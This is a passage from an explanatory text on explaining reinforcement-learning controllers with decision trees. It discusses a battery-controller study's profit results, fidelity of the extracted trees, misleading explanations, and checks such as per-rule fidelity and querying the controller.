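| Tree extracted from the network | €29.34 |
| Existing controller | €0 |
| Tree fitted to the existing controller's records | −€1,420.42 |

Butt and colleagues conclude that neither tree can replace the network. But they suggest that an owner who wants a simple, transparent system could replace the existing controller with the extracted tree, since the tree earns slightly more.

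The first conclusion is well supported, because the tree keeps only about 5% of the network's gain. Part of the loss may come from reducing the network's continuous charging current to "charge", "idle" and "discharge" before fitting the tree. The second conclusion is less certain, because a margin of €29 on one test set covering a few weeks of summer could easily disappear in winter. The last row shows the risk of replacing an old controller with a tree fitted to its logs.

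The extracted tree looks sensible as an explanation. It discharges the battery when the charge is above 90%, and otherwise its action depends on the electricity price and the price forecast, among other things. But the comparison measures profit rather than how often the tree's action matches the network's. Low profit doesn't show that the two often disagree, since a few expensive disagreements could account for most of the loss.

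### When an approximate explanation misleads

Any tree with less than perfect fidelity describes some decisions that the controller doesn't make. In the attic pipe example, a tree that tests only the room temperature has 98% fidelity but is wrong in all 20 states with a freezing pipe. A homeowner who trusted it would conclude that the controller ignores the pipe and might install an unnecessary second heater.

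A tree can also predict a controller's actions correctly from variables the controller doesn't use. If the supply pipe is hot exactly when the boiler runs, a tree that tests the pipe's temperature can have perfect fidelity on the logged states even though the network responds only to the boiler. The battery study may contain an example. On the real building's data, the tree for the best network tested the battery's charge and power, the price, the price forecast and humidity. When Butt and colleagues ran the same network on data from a simulated building, the new tree relied mainly on battery charge and solar output. Only the states had changed, so neither tree can be a complete account of how the network chooses actions.

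One reply is to publish the fidelity of each rule, since a single overall figure isn't enough, as the attic pipe shows. In the heating tree, the cold-house rule matches the controller in 96% of the states where it applies, the frost rule in 91% and the remaining rule in 95%. The engineer should also specify which states the figures cover, and can add separate figures for rare but important situations, such as a freezing pipe.

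An engineer can also mark the states where the tree and the controller disagree. Bewley recommends making such uncertainty explicit. While the controller is running, a program can compare its action with the tree's at every step and withhold the explanation whenever they differ. The program can also query the controller to test a claim about what would change the action. If the tree implies that the heating would go off at 1 °C outdoors, one query shows whether it would. These checks catch wrong actions but not wrong reasons, unless the engineer also queries states where the usual relationships fail, such as a hot pipe with an idle boiler.

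The most thorough reply is to deploy the tree itself. Its rules then describe the controller exactly, and any proof about them applies to the system in use. Bewley cites Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* in support of removing the black box where the stakes are high. A tree with two rules achieves the full return on cart-pole, but on the Karlsruhe battery, replacing the network with a tree would lose about 95% of the network's gain, and an owner might reasonably keep the network and accept an imperfect explanation.
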